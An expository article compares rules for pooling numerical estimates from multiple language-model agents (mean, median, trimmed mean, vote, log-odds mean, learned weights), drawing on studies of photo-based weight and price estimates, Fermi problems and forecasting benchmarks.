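# Combining Numerical Estimates from Many Language-Model Agents: Mean, Median, Trimmed Mean and Vote

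## Agents, estimates and the rules that combine them

Aggregation means turning several answers to one numerical question into a single number. An early example comes from 1907, when the statistician Francis Galton reported on about 800 visitors to an English agricultural fair who had guessed the weight of an ox. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, nine more than the ox's actual weight of 1,198, while the average visitor missed by far more. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, start from Galton's fair and treat pooling answers from AI systems as another instance of the same problem.

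Language models, programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, make it easy to assemble a crowd of estimators. Each instance of a model that supplies an estimate is an agent, and the trained model it runs on is its base model. Several agents may share a base model. The number an agent submits is its report, which may differ from its belief or preferred value. The aggregation rule is the fixed procedure that turns the reports into one number.

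### Where the reports come from

The simplest crowd is one model asked many times. Its estimates can differ because language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Agents that search for evidence diverge further, because each may read different articles. A second kind of crowd uses one base model with different prompts. *Stable LLM Ensemble* (2025), for instance, combines predictions from prompts with different worked examples. A third kind uses different base models, in the hope that models from different companies make different mistakes. Many systems mix these approaches. The survey of earlier work in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) includes a crowd of twelve models pooled by the median, and a set of nine forecasts per question from three models given three prompts each.

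The practice has gone furthest in forecasting. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) counts pooling several samples as part of the prevailing method in forecasting tournaments. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) describes two systems that companies run in production. xAI's Grok system reports the mean of eight independent forecasts. The AIA Forecaster, from the investment firm Bridgewater, uses ten agents that each search the news and give a probability. A supervisor agent then looks for disagreements, searches again, and replaces the mean of the ten with its own forecast only when its confidence is high. Zhang and Stadie also built a simpler system, which takes the median of eight forecasts.

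Scoring is the second large use. Developers often have one model grade the output of another, and a panel of graders can guard against the quirks of any single one. The best-known design, the Panel of LLM Evaluators, averages the graders' scores (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, *RoPoLL*, 2026). *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation, instead uses the median of three model judges' scores. Models also mark student work, and *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) compares several ways of pooling the marks of three models.

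In other studies, models estimate quantities that someone could look up or measure. Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the Machines*, asked three models to estimate weights and prices from photographs. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026) compares repeated samples of one model with a pool of three. The pool generally did as well or better, and on one task the mean percentage error fell from 109.52% to 72.11%, which is still very large.

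### Five rules

Call the reports x₁, x₂, …, xₙ, and call the same reports in ascending order s₁ ≤ s₂ ≤ … ≤ sₙ.

The mean is (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n. Every report enters it with equal weight, however far out it lies.

The median is the middle report. For odd n it is sₘ with m = (n + 1)/2. For even n the usual convention is to average the two middle reports, giving (sₘ + sₘ₊₁)/2 with m = n/2. Where a halfway value has no meaning, as with letter grades, a system needs another convention, such as always taking the lower of the two. This choice can affect accuracy. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), panels of four judges split evenly on 7.4% to 22.9% of the items, depending on the panel, and taking the higher middle report was more accurate than taking the lower one on nearly every panel.

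The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest reports and averages the rest: (sₖ₊₁ + … + sₙ₋ₖ)/(n − 2k). It equals the mean when k = 0 and the median when n is odd and only one report is left, so the designer can move the rule from the mean toward the median by increasing k.

The majority vote returns the value that the most agents submitted. This is strictly a plurality, since the winner may have well under half the votes when there are more than two possible answers. A vote needs no ordering of the answers, so it suits names or categories. With numbers, it ignores how far apart the answers are, so a report of 51 counts against 50 as much as a report of 400 does. For that reason, *Stable LLM Ensemble* uses the median for answers that have a natural order. The median and the vote give the same result on yes/no questions with an odd number of agents. If three judges report 1, 1 and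 0, both give 1, while the mean gives 0.67, a score that no judge awarded. *DLawBench* calls the median of three the "continuous-score analogue of majority voting". Across its 168,383 sets of three scores, replacing the median with the mean would have the most effect in the two categories that rely most on judgment, where more than half of the scores would move by over 0.05.

The geometric median combines reports that are lists of numbers, such as one judge's scores for accuracy, clarity and tone. It is the point y that minimizes ‖x₁ − y‖ + ‖x₂ − y‖ + … + ‖xₙ − y‖, where ‖xᵢ − y‖ is the straight-line distance between report i and y. It has no general closed formula, so in practice a program starts from a guess, replaces it with an average of the reports that gives more weight to those near the guess, and repeats until the point stops moving. For single numbers, the geometric median is the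 ordinary median.

Taking the median of each number in a list separately can produce an inconsistent result. Suppose three agents forecast a race between three candidates, and each is certain of a different winner. The reports are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of every column is 0, so the combined forecast gives every candidate zero probability of winning. The geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which sums to 1, but it does not guarantee consistency when the numbers must multiply. Dietrich and List give the example of three experts who estimate output per worker, the number of workers, and total output. Each expert's own figures are consistent, but their median estimates of €106,000 and 26 million workers multiply to €2,756 billion, while their median for total output is €2,900 billion. The averages of their estimates also fail to match.

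### One example, and what each rule minimises

Five agents estimate a quantity and report 48, 50, 51, 53 and 400. The last agent may have misread the unit. The mean is 120.4, far from all five reports. The median is 51. Dropping the lowest and highest reports gives a trimmed mean of (50 + 51 + 53)/3, or about 51.3. A vote has no winner because no two agents agree.

These differences arise because each rule minimises a different quantity. Talebirad and colleagues treat each rule as a way to find the number closest to all the reports taken together, under a different measure of closeness.

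The mean minimizes the total squared distance to the estimates. The total (x₁ − y)² + … + (xₙ − y)² has slope −2[(x₁ − y) + … + (xₙ − y)] in y, which is zero exactly when y is the mean. In the example the total is about 97,700 at 120.4 and about 121,800 at 51. Almost all of the total at 51 comes from squaring one gap of 349, so moving y about 69 closer to that outlier lowers the total even though it moves y away from the other estimates.

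The median minimizes the total absolute distance, |x₁ − y| + … + |xₙ − y|. Moving y from the median, 51, to 52 puts it one unit further from three reports (48, 50 and 51) and one unit closer to two (53 and 400), so the total rises from 355 to 356. Moving y down to 50 also raises the total to 356. These changes depend only on how many reports lie on each side, so the fifth agent could have reported 4 million without changing the result.

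The vote minimises a cruder measure, the number of reports that differ from the result. If c of the n agents submitted a value, choosing it leaves n − c mismatches, so the most frequent value leaves the fewest.

All of these distances measure how far the result is from the agents' reports, not from the true value. If all five agents are 20 too high, every rule above returns a number about 20 too high.

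The mean also depends on the scale used. Averaging the logarithms of the reports and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is about 76 in the example instead of 120.4. The median is 51 on either scale, because taking logarithms does not change the order of the reports. This is convenient for prices, or for quantities that agents may misjudge by a factor of ten, because the designer does not have to decide which scale is the natural one.

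### How many bad reports a rule can take

A corrupted agent is one whose report is wrong through failure, manipulation or hostile control. The standard measure of protection against such agents is the breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push the result arbitrarily far. *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) gives a breakdown point of 1/n for the mean of n reports, since a single large enough report can move the mean by any amount. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives (k + 1)/n for a trimmed mean that drops k reports at each end, since trimming can remove k corrupted reports on one side but not k + 1. The median's breakdown point is (n + 1)/2 rounded down, divided by n. This is 3/5 for five agents and 5/10 for ten, and it approaches one half as the group grows.

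Some papers give slightly lower breakdown points for the same behaviour because they define the term differently. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (Park, Kim and Wang, 2019) defines the breakdown point as the largest share of bad estimates that a rule can withstand, which is 2/5 for the median of five estimates and 0 for the mean.

The geometric median has the same breakdown point as the ordinary median, one half. However, *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) points out that the classical proof assumes that only one point minimises the total distance, which is not always true. In large groups, one half is also the highest breakdown point a rule can have if adding a constant to every report must add the same constant to the result. Without that condition, a rule that always returns the same number has a breakdown point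 of 1, as *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes.

Votes need separate treatment. On a yes/no question corrupted agents must make up half of the group before they can overturn the rest, provided the rest agree. With many possible answers the others may be scattered, and then a few colluding agents suffice. Suppose the agent that reported 48 in the example also switches to 400:

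| Rule | One report of 400 | Two reports of 400 | Breakdown point, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 120.4 | 190.8 | 1/5 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 51.3 | 168 | 2/5 |
| Median | 51 | 53 | 3/5 |
| Majority vote | no winner | 400 | depends on how far the others agree |

The median has moved from 51 to 53. As long as corrupted agents are a minority, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. They can still shift it within that range, so this bound offers little protection if honest agents disagree widely.

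The breakdown point has another limitation that matters a good deal for language models. Its definition assumes that a report can be arbitrarily extreme, so it needs adapting for bounded scales such as probabilities and marks. In a mean of ten probabilities, one corrupted agent can shift the result by at most ten percentage points. Forcing the result to the end of the scale takes three of five agents with the median but all five with the mean, which reverses the usual ranking of the two rules. The case for the median is strongest for open-ended quantities such as prices.

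### The price of the median

The median protects against extreme reports by ignoring most of the numerical information. If errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², the mean of n reports has variance σ²/n. For large n, the variance of the median is about 57% larger (a factor of π/2), so the median needs about 157 agents to match the precision of the mean with 100.

Using the median instead of the mean loses less precision in small groups. Park and colleagues simulated ten million samples for each group size and found that the ratio of the median's variance to the mean's was 1.35 for three reports, 1.43 for five and 1.50 for nine. For ten it was only 1.38, because the median of an even-sized group is the average of the two middle reports. The median of ten reports is therefore about as precise as the mean of seven.

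All this holds for normal errors. When very large errors are common, the median can have a lower variance than the mean. Under the double-exponential distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal distribution, the median has half the variance of the mean in large samples.

Human forecasts offer some evidence of how much accuracy is lost by using the median instead of the mean. In *Combining Forecasts (Part 1)*, Steinhardt and Jagadeesan pooled a university class's answers to five questions. The mean beat 91.5% of the students, the trimmed mean 86.4% and the median 68.4%, though five questions are too few to be conclusive. For language models, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules on ten forecasts per question. It uses the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better. The median scored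 0.1138, the mean 0.1140 and the trimmed mean 0.1142, against 0.1182 for a single forecast. Pooling helped, but the choice of rule made almost no difference. One likely reason is that probabilities are bounded, so no agent can report an outlier like 400. Another is that the 57% applies only to the independent part of the agents' errors, and errors that all agents share are the same under every rule.

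### What trust in the median rests on

Three assumptions stand behind the median's good name, and experiments with language models, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test each one.

One condition is that errors fall on both sides of the truth. Dietrich and List require each agent to have a better than even chance of not overestimating the quantity, and a better than even chance of not underestimating it, whatever the circumstances. If the agents are also independent and equally reliable, the probability that the median is exactly right approaches 1 as the group grows. Dietrich and List call these conditions very unrealistic, because people who share evidence can all be misled by it together. If circumstances are sometimes misleading, adding agents still helps as long as the misleading cases are the rarer ones, but accuracy levels off below certainty.

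Language models give reason to doubt this assumption in particular. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, every single model and every pooling rule, including the median, gave marks that were on average 1.5 to 3.6 too low. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities, thirty samples from one small model were equivalent to only 1.10 independent samples.

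The median also needs corrupted agents to be a minority. This condition is harder to meet when agents' failures are not independent, because a single cause may corrupt most of the group at once. For example, agents built on the same base model can all mishandle the same input, and agents that search the same news archive can all find the same false article.

Finally, the reports must not depend on the rule. An agent with a stake in the result might change its report to influence that result, and how much it gains depends on the rule. An agent's target is the result it prefers, and a rule is strategyproof if no agent can ever gain by reporting something other than its target. The mean is not strategyproof. If four agents report 48, 50, 51 and 53, and a fifth has a target of 60, a report of 60 from the fifth agent gives a mean of 52.4, while a report of 98 gives exactly 60. The median is 51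 in both cases.

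## Weights and prices judged from photographs

Guessing a weight or a price from a photograph is much like guessing the weight of Galton's ox. The true answer is on record, and a guess can be wrong by almost any factor, so the median's resistance to extreme guesses can be useful. Talebirad and colleagues gave this task to three vision-language models, which accept both images and text: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-72B and Meta's Llama 3.2 11B Vision, in the versions available in June 2025.

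### Three models and 300 photographs

The photographs showed 100 items drawn at random from each of three datasets: people with their body weights, small objects with their masses, and products from Amazon's Canadian site with their prices. The prompt asked only for a best numeric estimate, and a cap of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) left no room for written reasoning. A second version of each prompt added the person's height, the object's dimensions or the product's title.

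For people and objects, each model answered 15 times at each of five temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, for a total of 225 answers per image. The results also cover temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word, so its answers hardly vary. For products, each model answered once, at temperature 0.

Talebirad and colleagues scored each pooled estimate by its rank percentile, the share of individual answers to the same image that were closer to the truth. Zero is the best score, and they took 0.5 as the score of an average individual. The median scored better than the mean in every comparison they could test, with p below 0.001. Their preferred method, the median of the three models' answers at temperature 0, scored between 0.29 and 0.35 depending on the dataset and the prompt. On average it beat 68% of the individual answers, close to the 65% that Simoiu and colleagues found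 for human crowds in 2019.

### Why the median won

Guesses of positive quantities tend to have a long upper tail. A guess for a $30 product can be at most $30 too low, but a model that mistakes the product for a luxury version can easily guess $90 too high. One such guess raises the mean a lot but hardly moves the median.

The tail explains why the mean did badly. For the median to do well, the guesses also have to bracket the truth, with some above it and some below. Suppose a man weighs 180 pounds and the models guess 165, 176 and 230. The median misses by 4 pounds, while the individual guesses miss by 23 on average. Now suppose the guesses are 140, 150 and 165. The median misses by 30 pounds and the mean by about 28. The closest guess is 15 pounds too low, so any rule that stays within the range of the guesses will miss by at least 15 pounds.

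In one favourable example from the study, Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini guessed the weight of a person in a photograph too low, Llama 3.2 guessed too high, and the median was closer to the truth than any single model's estimate. Talebirad and colleagues build this pattern into their mathematical model, which assumes that each language model's errors have a median of zero and that different models' errors are nearly uncorrelated. They justify the assumption by citing the models' different designs and training and the success of pooling, but they do not report the correlations between the errors.

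### Different models or more samples

On people and objects, pooling the answers from all temperatures did not differ significantly from pooling only those at temperature 0. Extra samples from a single model lowered its relative error only slightly and cost more. Most of the improvement came from combining the three models.

One would expect this if a model's samples scatter around its own typical answer. If Qwen2's guesses for the 180-pound man centre on 165, then 75 samples give a very steady estimate of 165. Moving the estimate past the true weight requires a model whose guesses centre on a different value.

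Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found something similar with newer small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models estimated the number of plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs, with true counts between 38 and 589. Discussion improved the estimates of groups of three different models, but did not improve those of three copies of the same model.

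Simple pooling also helped little in their results. The average squared error of single answers, on a logarithmic scale, was equivalent to missing by a factor of about 3.0, and averaging one answer from each model reduced this only to about 2.8. Google's model alone did better than the mixed groups, even after discussion within those groups. When the task was rating research papers, Anthropic's model was the best of the three. Talebirad and colleagues likewise found that single models sometimes had the lowest error, but that none was best on every task. The practical reason to mix models is that the designer does not need to know in advance which one to trust.

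Models with different names can still behave alike. Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse by Reasoning*, sorted 25 models into groups by the similarity of their written reasoning and took the most typical model from each of three groups. On two sets of forecasting questions, these three did better than all 25 pooled. Picking the most dissimilar models did not help consistently, so the gain seems to come from covering the main kinds of behaviour without counting any one kind many times.

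### What beating 68% of answers means

When three models give one answer each, the median is the middle answer. It can never be the worst of the three, because one of the outer answers is always at least as far from the truth. The median therefore has some built-in advantage over a randomly chosen answer, provided the middle answer is sometimes the closest.

The price scores are also harder to interpret because each product has only three individual answers and the median is one of them, so the score depends on how the ranking treats an answer compared with itself. If the score counts only strictly closer answers, a randomly chosen model averages 1/3. The median's 0.311 without product titles is then barely better, and the middle model was closest on only about 7% of products. If a tie counts as half, a random model averages 0.5, and 0.311 would mean that the middle model was closest on about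 57%. Talebirad and colleagues compare the score with 0.5 but do not state their rule for ties. The results for people and objects depend less on this rule because each image has many individual answers.

A rank also doesn't show how large an error is. When the models saw only the product's picture, the median's mean relative error on price was 88%. Adding the title cut it to 45%, which is still $18 on a $40 product. Adding a person's height or an object's dimensions made no significant difference in the other two tasks. Talebirad and colleagues suggest that a title resolves the main uncertainty, which is what the product is, whereas height does not reveal a person's build and dimensions do not reveal an object's material.

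An estimate can be at most 100% too low but has no limit on the high side, so a few large overestimates can dominate the average relative error. Yokomizo, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *PhysQuantAgent* by dividing the smaller of the true and estimated mass by the larger, so that half the true mass and double the true mass both score 0.5. They tested newer models on videos of about 300 everyday objects with a median mass of 80 grams. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.72, the score of an estimate 28% too low or 39% too high. Marking the object's measured length and height on the image raised the average to 0.75. A single newer model therefore still makes sizable errors on this kind of task, though the study did not test whether the true mass falls between the estimates of several such models.

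### Eight quantities without photographs

*Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* tests whether pooling helps stronger models on written questions. It uses GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of its eight tasks are Fermi problems, which require rough estimates of large or obscure quantities. In the other three, the models estimate the next value in a series: the average 2024 share prices of Google and Amazon, and the number of Disney+ subscribers at the end of that year. The prompts left out the companies' names so that the models could not simply recall the figures. Each model answered every question 30 times, and a separate pool combined ten answers from each.

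The study pools by the mean, and compares the error of the mean with the average error of the individual answers. In the mixed pool the mean had the lower error on all eight tasks. On daily blood donations, for instance, the error fell from 34.6% to 15.8%. Arithmetic guarantees the direction of this result, however. If x̄ is the mean of the answers and t the truth, then

|x̄ − t| ≤ (|x₁ − t| + … + |xₙ − t|)/n.

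The error of the mean equals the average individual error when no answers fall on opposite sides of the truth, so the gap between the two errors shows how much bracketing there was. In an extreme case, none of Claude's 30 estimates of Amazon's share price was too high, so both errors were 22.55%.

The study also lists medians, which allow a comparison it does not include. In the table below, each model's figure is the median of its 30 answers, and the last two columns describe the mixed pool.

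| Quantity | True value | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Error of mean | Error of median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average yearly income worldwide ($) | 11,428 | 14,000 | 14,200 | 12,000 | 13% | 15% |
| Rebuilding the New York subway ($ billion) | 450 | 900 | 1,050 | 278 | 72% | 11% |
| Restaurant spending per person ($) | 2,796 | 3,250 | 2,825 | 2,100 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Gasoline used in a car's lifetime (litres) | 19,200 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 37,500 | 42% | 17% |
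| Units of blood donated daily | 40,700 | 34,500 | 40,000 | 75,000 | 16% | 2% |
| Google share price ($) | 162.88 | 127.50 | 122 | 135 | 11% | 12% |
| Amazon share price ($) | 184.63 | 150.50 | 130.50 | 145 | 15% | 20% |
| Disney+ subscribers (million) | 158.6 | 158 | 157 | 156 | 0.9% | 0.4% |

The three models' medians fell on both sides of the truth for only three of the eight quantities: the subway, restaurant spending and blood donations. For the other five, all three models erred in the same direction. The pooled median was closer to the truth than the pooled mean for five of the eight quantities, including the three where the models' medians fell on both sides.

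The mean was closer than the median to the true value on income and on both share prices. The share prices show that a long tail can help. Most answers were too low, so the higher ones pulled the mean toward the true price but had little effect on the median. Eight tasks is a small sample, and chance also affected the results. For example, the pooled median for Google was $143.50, higher than the median of any of the three models in its own 30 runs.

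Each answer also came with a range that the model was supposed to be 90% sure contained the true value. Averaged over the eight tasks, these ranges contained it 74% of the time for GPT-5, 66% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. In the mixed pool, individual ranges contained it 71% of the time, still short of 90%. Averaging all the lower ends and all the upper ends in the mixed pool produced a range that contained the true value on all eight tasks, compared with five or six when each model's ranges were averaged separately. This is some evidence that different models' errors partly offset each other in the ranges, even when mixing models does not improve the central estimates. Wider ranges also tended to go with larger errors, but that may only mean that hard questions produce both.

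### Photographs on which every model errs the same way

When recent models estimate food weights from photographs, bracketing tends to fail for heavy portions. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Vision–Language Models for Food Image Recognition and Portion Size Estimation*, Marchetti, Capezzone and colleagues (2026) weighed 870 items of food and drink shown in 200 photographs, mostly of canteen meals. They examined the errors of eight models in detail, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. For portions below the median weight of 126 grams, the models' typical errors were within 16 grams in either direction. For the heaviest quarter of portions, all eight models guessed too low, by a median of 33 to 94 grams. Servings of water typically weighed about 330 grams, but nearly every estimate was 200 or 250.

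The likely reason is that the models rely on what a normal serving weighs. Marchetti and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and suggest that for water the models assume the capacity of a standard glass instead of judging how full it is. Fridolfsson, Sjöberg and colleagues (2025) had already found the same pattern in *Performance Evaluation of 3 Large Language Models for Nutritional Content Estimation*, which tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 52 photographs. For every extra 100 grams of food, the models' errors shifted downward by 30 to 44 grams. GPT-4o estimated that one 480-gram plate of lentil curry weighed 255 grams.

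If models share this habit, whether their estimates fall on both sides of the true value depends on the item. Their errors can cancel on ordinary portions but produce an underestimate on large ones. A score averaged over 100 assorted photographs, such as the rank percentile, can look good even when the median fails on the unusual items for which someone might most want an estimate.

The wording of the prompt can also push all the models in one direction. Nakagawa and Yamamoto (2026), in *A Japanese-Dietitian Prompt Systematically Shifts Portion Estimates in LLM-Based Nutrient Estimation*, asked six models from three companies for the energy content of photographed meals. On average, the models overestimated small Japanese cafeteria dishes and underestimated larger American meals. Telling them to answer as a Japanese dietitian familiar with standard Japanese portions lowered every model's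 average estimate on both sets of photographs. On the Japanese dishes, the drop ranged from 2 kilocalories for GPT-4o, too small to be significant on its own, to 63 for Gemini Flash. Systems that pool different models usually send them all the same prompt, and with this one the median of their answers would also have moved down.

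## Probability forecasts pooled across models

The usual argument for the median is weaker for probabilities than for prices, because probabilities are bounded. The best-known early test of pooled forecasts from language models nevertheless used the median.

### Twelve models and 925 people

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, 31 yes/no questions. The questions came from a tournament on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events, and ranged from air quality in Delhi to the price of Bitcoin. The researchers asked each model each question three times within 48 hours of its opening, before anyone knew the outcome. They then took the median of the answers to each question, about 32 after some refusals and technical failures.

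The models' median had an average Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.19 for the median of the human forecasters in a tournament of 925 people. The difference was not significant (p = 0.85), but the models scored significantly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which gives 0.25.

With 31 questions, finding no clear difference between the two crowds is weak evidence that they are equally good. The spread of the scores implies a 95% interval of about 0.08 on either side of the observed difference, so the models could be anywhere from 0.09 worse than the humans to 0.07 better. Their lead over a constant forecast of 50% was only 0.05. A single question can raise a crowd's average score by 0.03 if the crowd gave 5% to an event that then happened.

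Schoenegger and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a chosen limit. They found the two crowds equivalent within a limit of 0.081, which they call "quite wide". The tests treat the two sets of scores as independent, although both crowds answered the same questions. Comparing the scores question by question would probably have given a more precise result.

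Three of the twelve models beat the median forecast: GPT-4 (0.15), GPT-4 with web search (0.16) and Google's Bard (0.19). The worst, Cohere's Coral, scored 0.38. Taking the median limited the effect of Coral's poor forecasts. The study did not compare the median with the mean, so it doesn't show which of the two was better.

The models also leaned toward "yes". Their average forecast was 57%, but only 14 of the 31 events (45%) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the median counteracts this lean, but that seems to overstate its effect. A median can offset a lean only if enough agents lean the other way, and the median of all the individual forecasts was 60%. The pooled forecasts still did well.

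In a second experiment, GPT-4 and Claude 2 could revise their forecasts after seeing the human median. GPT-4's score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging the model's forecast with the human median gave significantly better scores than the models' revisions.

### Fifteen models and 254 market questions

*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) compares several rules on a larger and more recent set of questions. The questions come from Manifold, where people bet play money on future events, and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026. Ten of the fifteen models were cloud models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Pro, and the other five were small enough to run on a local machine. Each model gave one probability per question after brief reasoning, without searching the web.

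The answer to an old question may already be in a model's training data, a problem called leakage. The most recent training cutoff among the fifteen models was August 2025, so Douven based the main comparison on 94 questions that resolved after 1 September 2025.

One of the rules in the comparison is the log-odds mean. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). They are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it, and they grow without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The rule averages the agents' log-odds and turns the average, L, back into a probability:

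L = [ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))]/n

pooled probability = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴸ)

If three models report probabilities of 50%, 80% and 99%, their log-odds are 0, 1.39 and 4.60. The average of these log-odds is 1.99, which converts back to a probability of 88%. The mean of the three probabilities is 76% and the median is 80%.

Some theorists recommend the log-odds mean for forecasters who are well calibrated and whose judgments are independent given the outcome. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the events given an 80% chance happen.) The log-odds mean gives heavy weight to confident reports, so one extreme report can change the result a lot. Suppose nine agents report 50% and a tenth reports 0.1%. The mean is 45% and the log-odds mean is 33%. If the tenth agent reports 0.0001% instead, the mean is still 45%, but the log-odds mean falls to 20%. A report of exactly 0%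 forces the result to 0% unless another agent reports 100%, in which case the result is undefined. Designers who use the log-odds mean usually need to limit how close reports can be to 0% or 100%.

On the 94 later questions, the mean of all fifteen models scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The log-odds mean did worse than the median. Douven also scored the local and cloud models as separate groups, both on the later questions and on an initial set of 208, most of which resolved before September 2025:

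| Rule | Local models, 208 questions | Cloud models, 208 questions | Local models, 94 later questions | Cloud models, 94 later questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.345 | 0.254 | 0.340 | 0.312 |
| Median | 0.368 | 0.275 | 0.354 | 0.343 |
| Log-odds mean | 0.399 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.360 |

The three rules rank in the same order in every column. Every score is worse than 0.25, so a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better than all of these pools.

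### Did the mean capture more signal?

Douven suggests that averaging "captures more signal than the median" in this setting. A simpler explanation is that the mean produced less extreme probabilities.

The best evidence on whether the forecasts contain any signal is their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. Perfect forecasts score 1, and forecasts unrelated to the outcomes score about 0.5. On the 94 later questions, the mean's AUC was 0.498.

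Now suppose that forecasts carry no information at all, and that half of the events happen. A forecast of p then scores (1 − p)² half of the time and p² the other half, so its average score is

0.25 + (p − 0.5)².

Only the distance from 50% matters. To see what this does to the rules, take the reports of 50%, 80% and 99% again and suppose that the agents give them on two questions, one of which resolves yes and the other no:

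| Rule | Pooled forecast | Score if yes | Score if no | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 76% | 0.056 | 0.583 | 0.319 |
| Median | 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 | 0.340 |
| Log-odds mean | 88% | 0.014 | 0.775 | 0.395 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The mean beats the median, and the median beats the log-odds mean, as in Douven's data, but none of the three distinguishes between the two questions. The mean is often nearer 50% than the median because reports on the far side of 50% pull it back, while the median does not depend on how far away those reports are.

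The same formula gives a rough estimate of the confidence needed to produce Douven's scores. If the forecasts had no signal, a score of 0.313 would correspond to a typical distance of 25 percentage points from 50%, and a score of 0.343 to about 30 points, so a five-point difference in confidence would explain the entire gap.

This doesn't prove that the mean had no advantage in signal. Douven does not report the median's AUC, and with 94 questions the uncertainty in an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.12 either way. A fairer test would correct each rule's confidence before comparing the scores. The standard correction, Platt scaling, replaces the log-odds x of each forecast with a + bx, where a and b are fitted to resolved questions. Forecasts move toward 50% if b is below 1 and away from it if b is above 1. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that Platt scaling improved the Brier scores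 of tournament entries by 0.016 on yes/no questions. That is about half the gap between Douven's mean and median, achieved without changing the pooling rule.

The mean and median of the AIA Forecaster's ten forecasts scored almost the same. The agents that made them shared one design and could search the news, so their forecasts were informative and probably close together. The choice between mean and median matters more when the agents disagree widely, as a 7-billion-parameter model and Claude Opus often will.

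### Weights learned from earlier questions

Douven also tested two rules that learn from past results how to combine the fifteen reports. Logistic regression gives each model a weight w and computes

pooled probability = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), with z = b + w₁p₁ + … + w₁₅p₁₅.

Douven fitted the weights to 160 questions that resolved before September 2025 and applied them to the 94 later ones. The weighted combination scored 0.241, the best of any rule that used all fifteen models and slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%. A small neural network, which can also learn more complicated combinations, scored 0.264, better than any single model but worse than the constant forecast.

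Nine of the fifteen weights were negative, so a higher probability from one of those nine models lowers the pooled forecast. Negative weights can make sense when models share a bias. Suppose models A and B both tend to give probabilities that are too high, but A also has relevant information that B lacks. If both give 80%, the shared bias may be the whole explanation. If A gives 80% and B gives 50%, A's higher forecast probably reflects its extra information. Subtracting B's forecast from A's removes some of what they have in common and keeps more of the information that only A has.

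The mean, median and trimmed mean can't return a probability outside the range of the models' forecasts. When every model forecasts 80%, all three return 80%, whereas a rule with negative weights can return 50%.

Douven then searched for simple formulas that imitate a neural network of this kind. The simplest useful one subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference d into the forecast 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ). It scored 0.243 on the later questions, almost as good as the regression on all fifteen models. Douven takes this as a sign that a few complementary error patterns account for most of the benefit.

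The formula's caution probably accounts for some of it too. The difference d ranges from −1 to 1, so the forecasts range only from 27% to 73%, and they are exactly 50% whenever the two models agree. The test was also not fully independent, because about half of its 94 questions were among the 208 used to train the network that the formula imitates.

The regression's record against the mean also fits this explanation. It was closer to the outcome on only 46 of the 94 questions, yet its average score was 23% lower. A cautious forecast would show this pattern against a confident but uninformative one, losing narrowly on about half of the questions and winning by a wide margin on the rest. Caution is unlikely to be the full explanation, however, because the AUCs of the regression (0.633) and the neural network (0.657) are both higher than chance alone would usually produce with 94 questions.

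The weights themselves are less certain. Fifteen weights are a lot to estimate from 160 questions, especially when the models' reports are correlated, and a different sample could change the sign of some of them. The models had also seen some of the answers during their training, so the weights partly reflect which models remembered those answers. Douven leaves open whether fitting the weights to questions whose answers the models had not seen would give the same result.

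### Questions whose answers the models had seen

Leakage greatly affected how good individual models appeared. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was on the right side of 50% for 70% of the questions that resolved before its training cutoff, but only 44% of those that resolved later. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 78% and 51%. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the fifteen models on the initial 208 questions but ninth on the 94 later ones, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small local model, rose from fourteenth to sixth.

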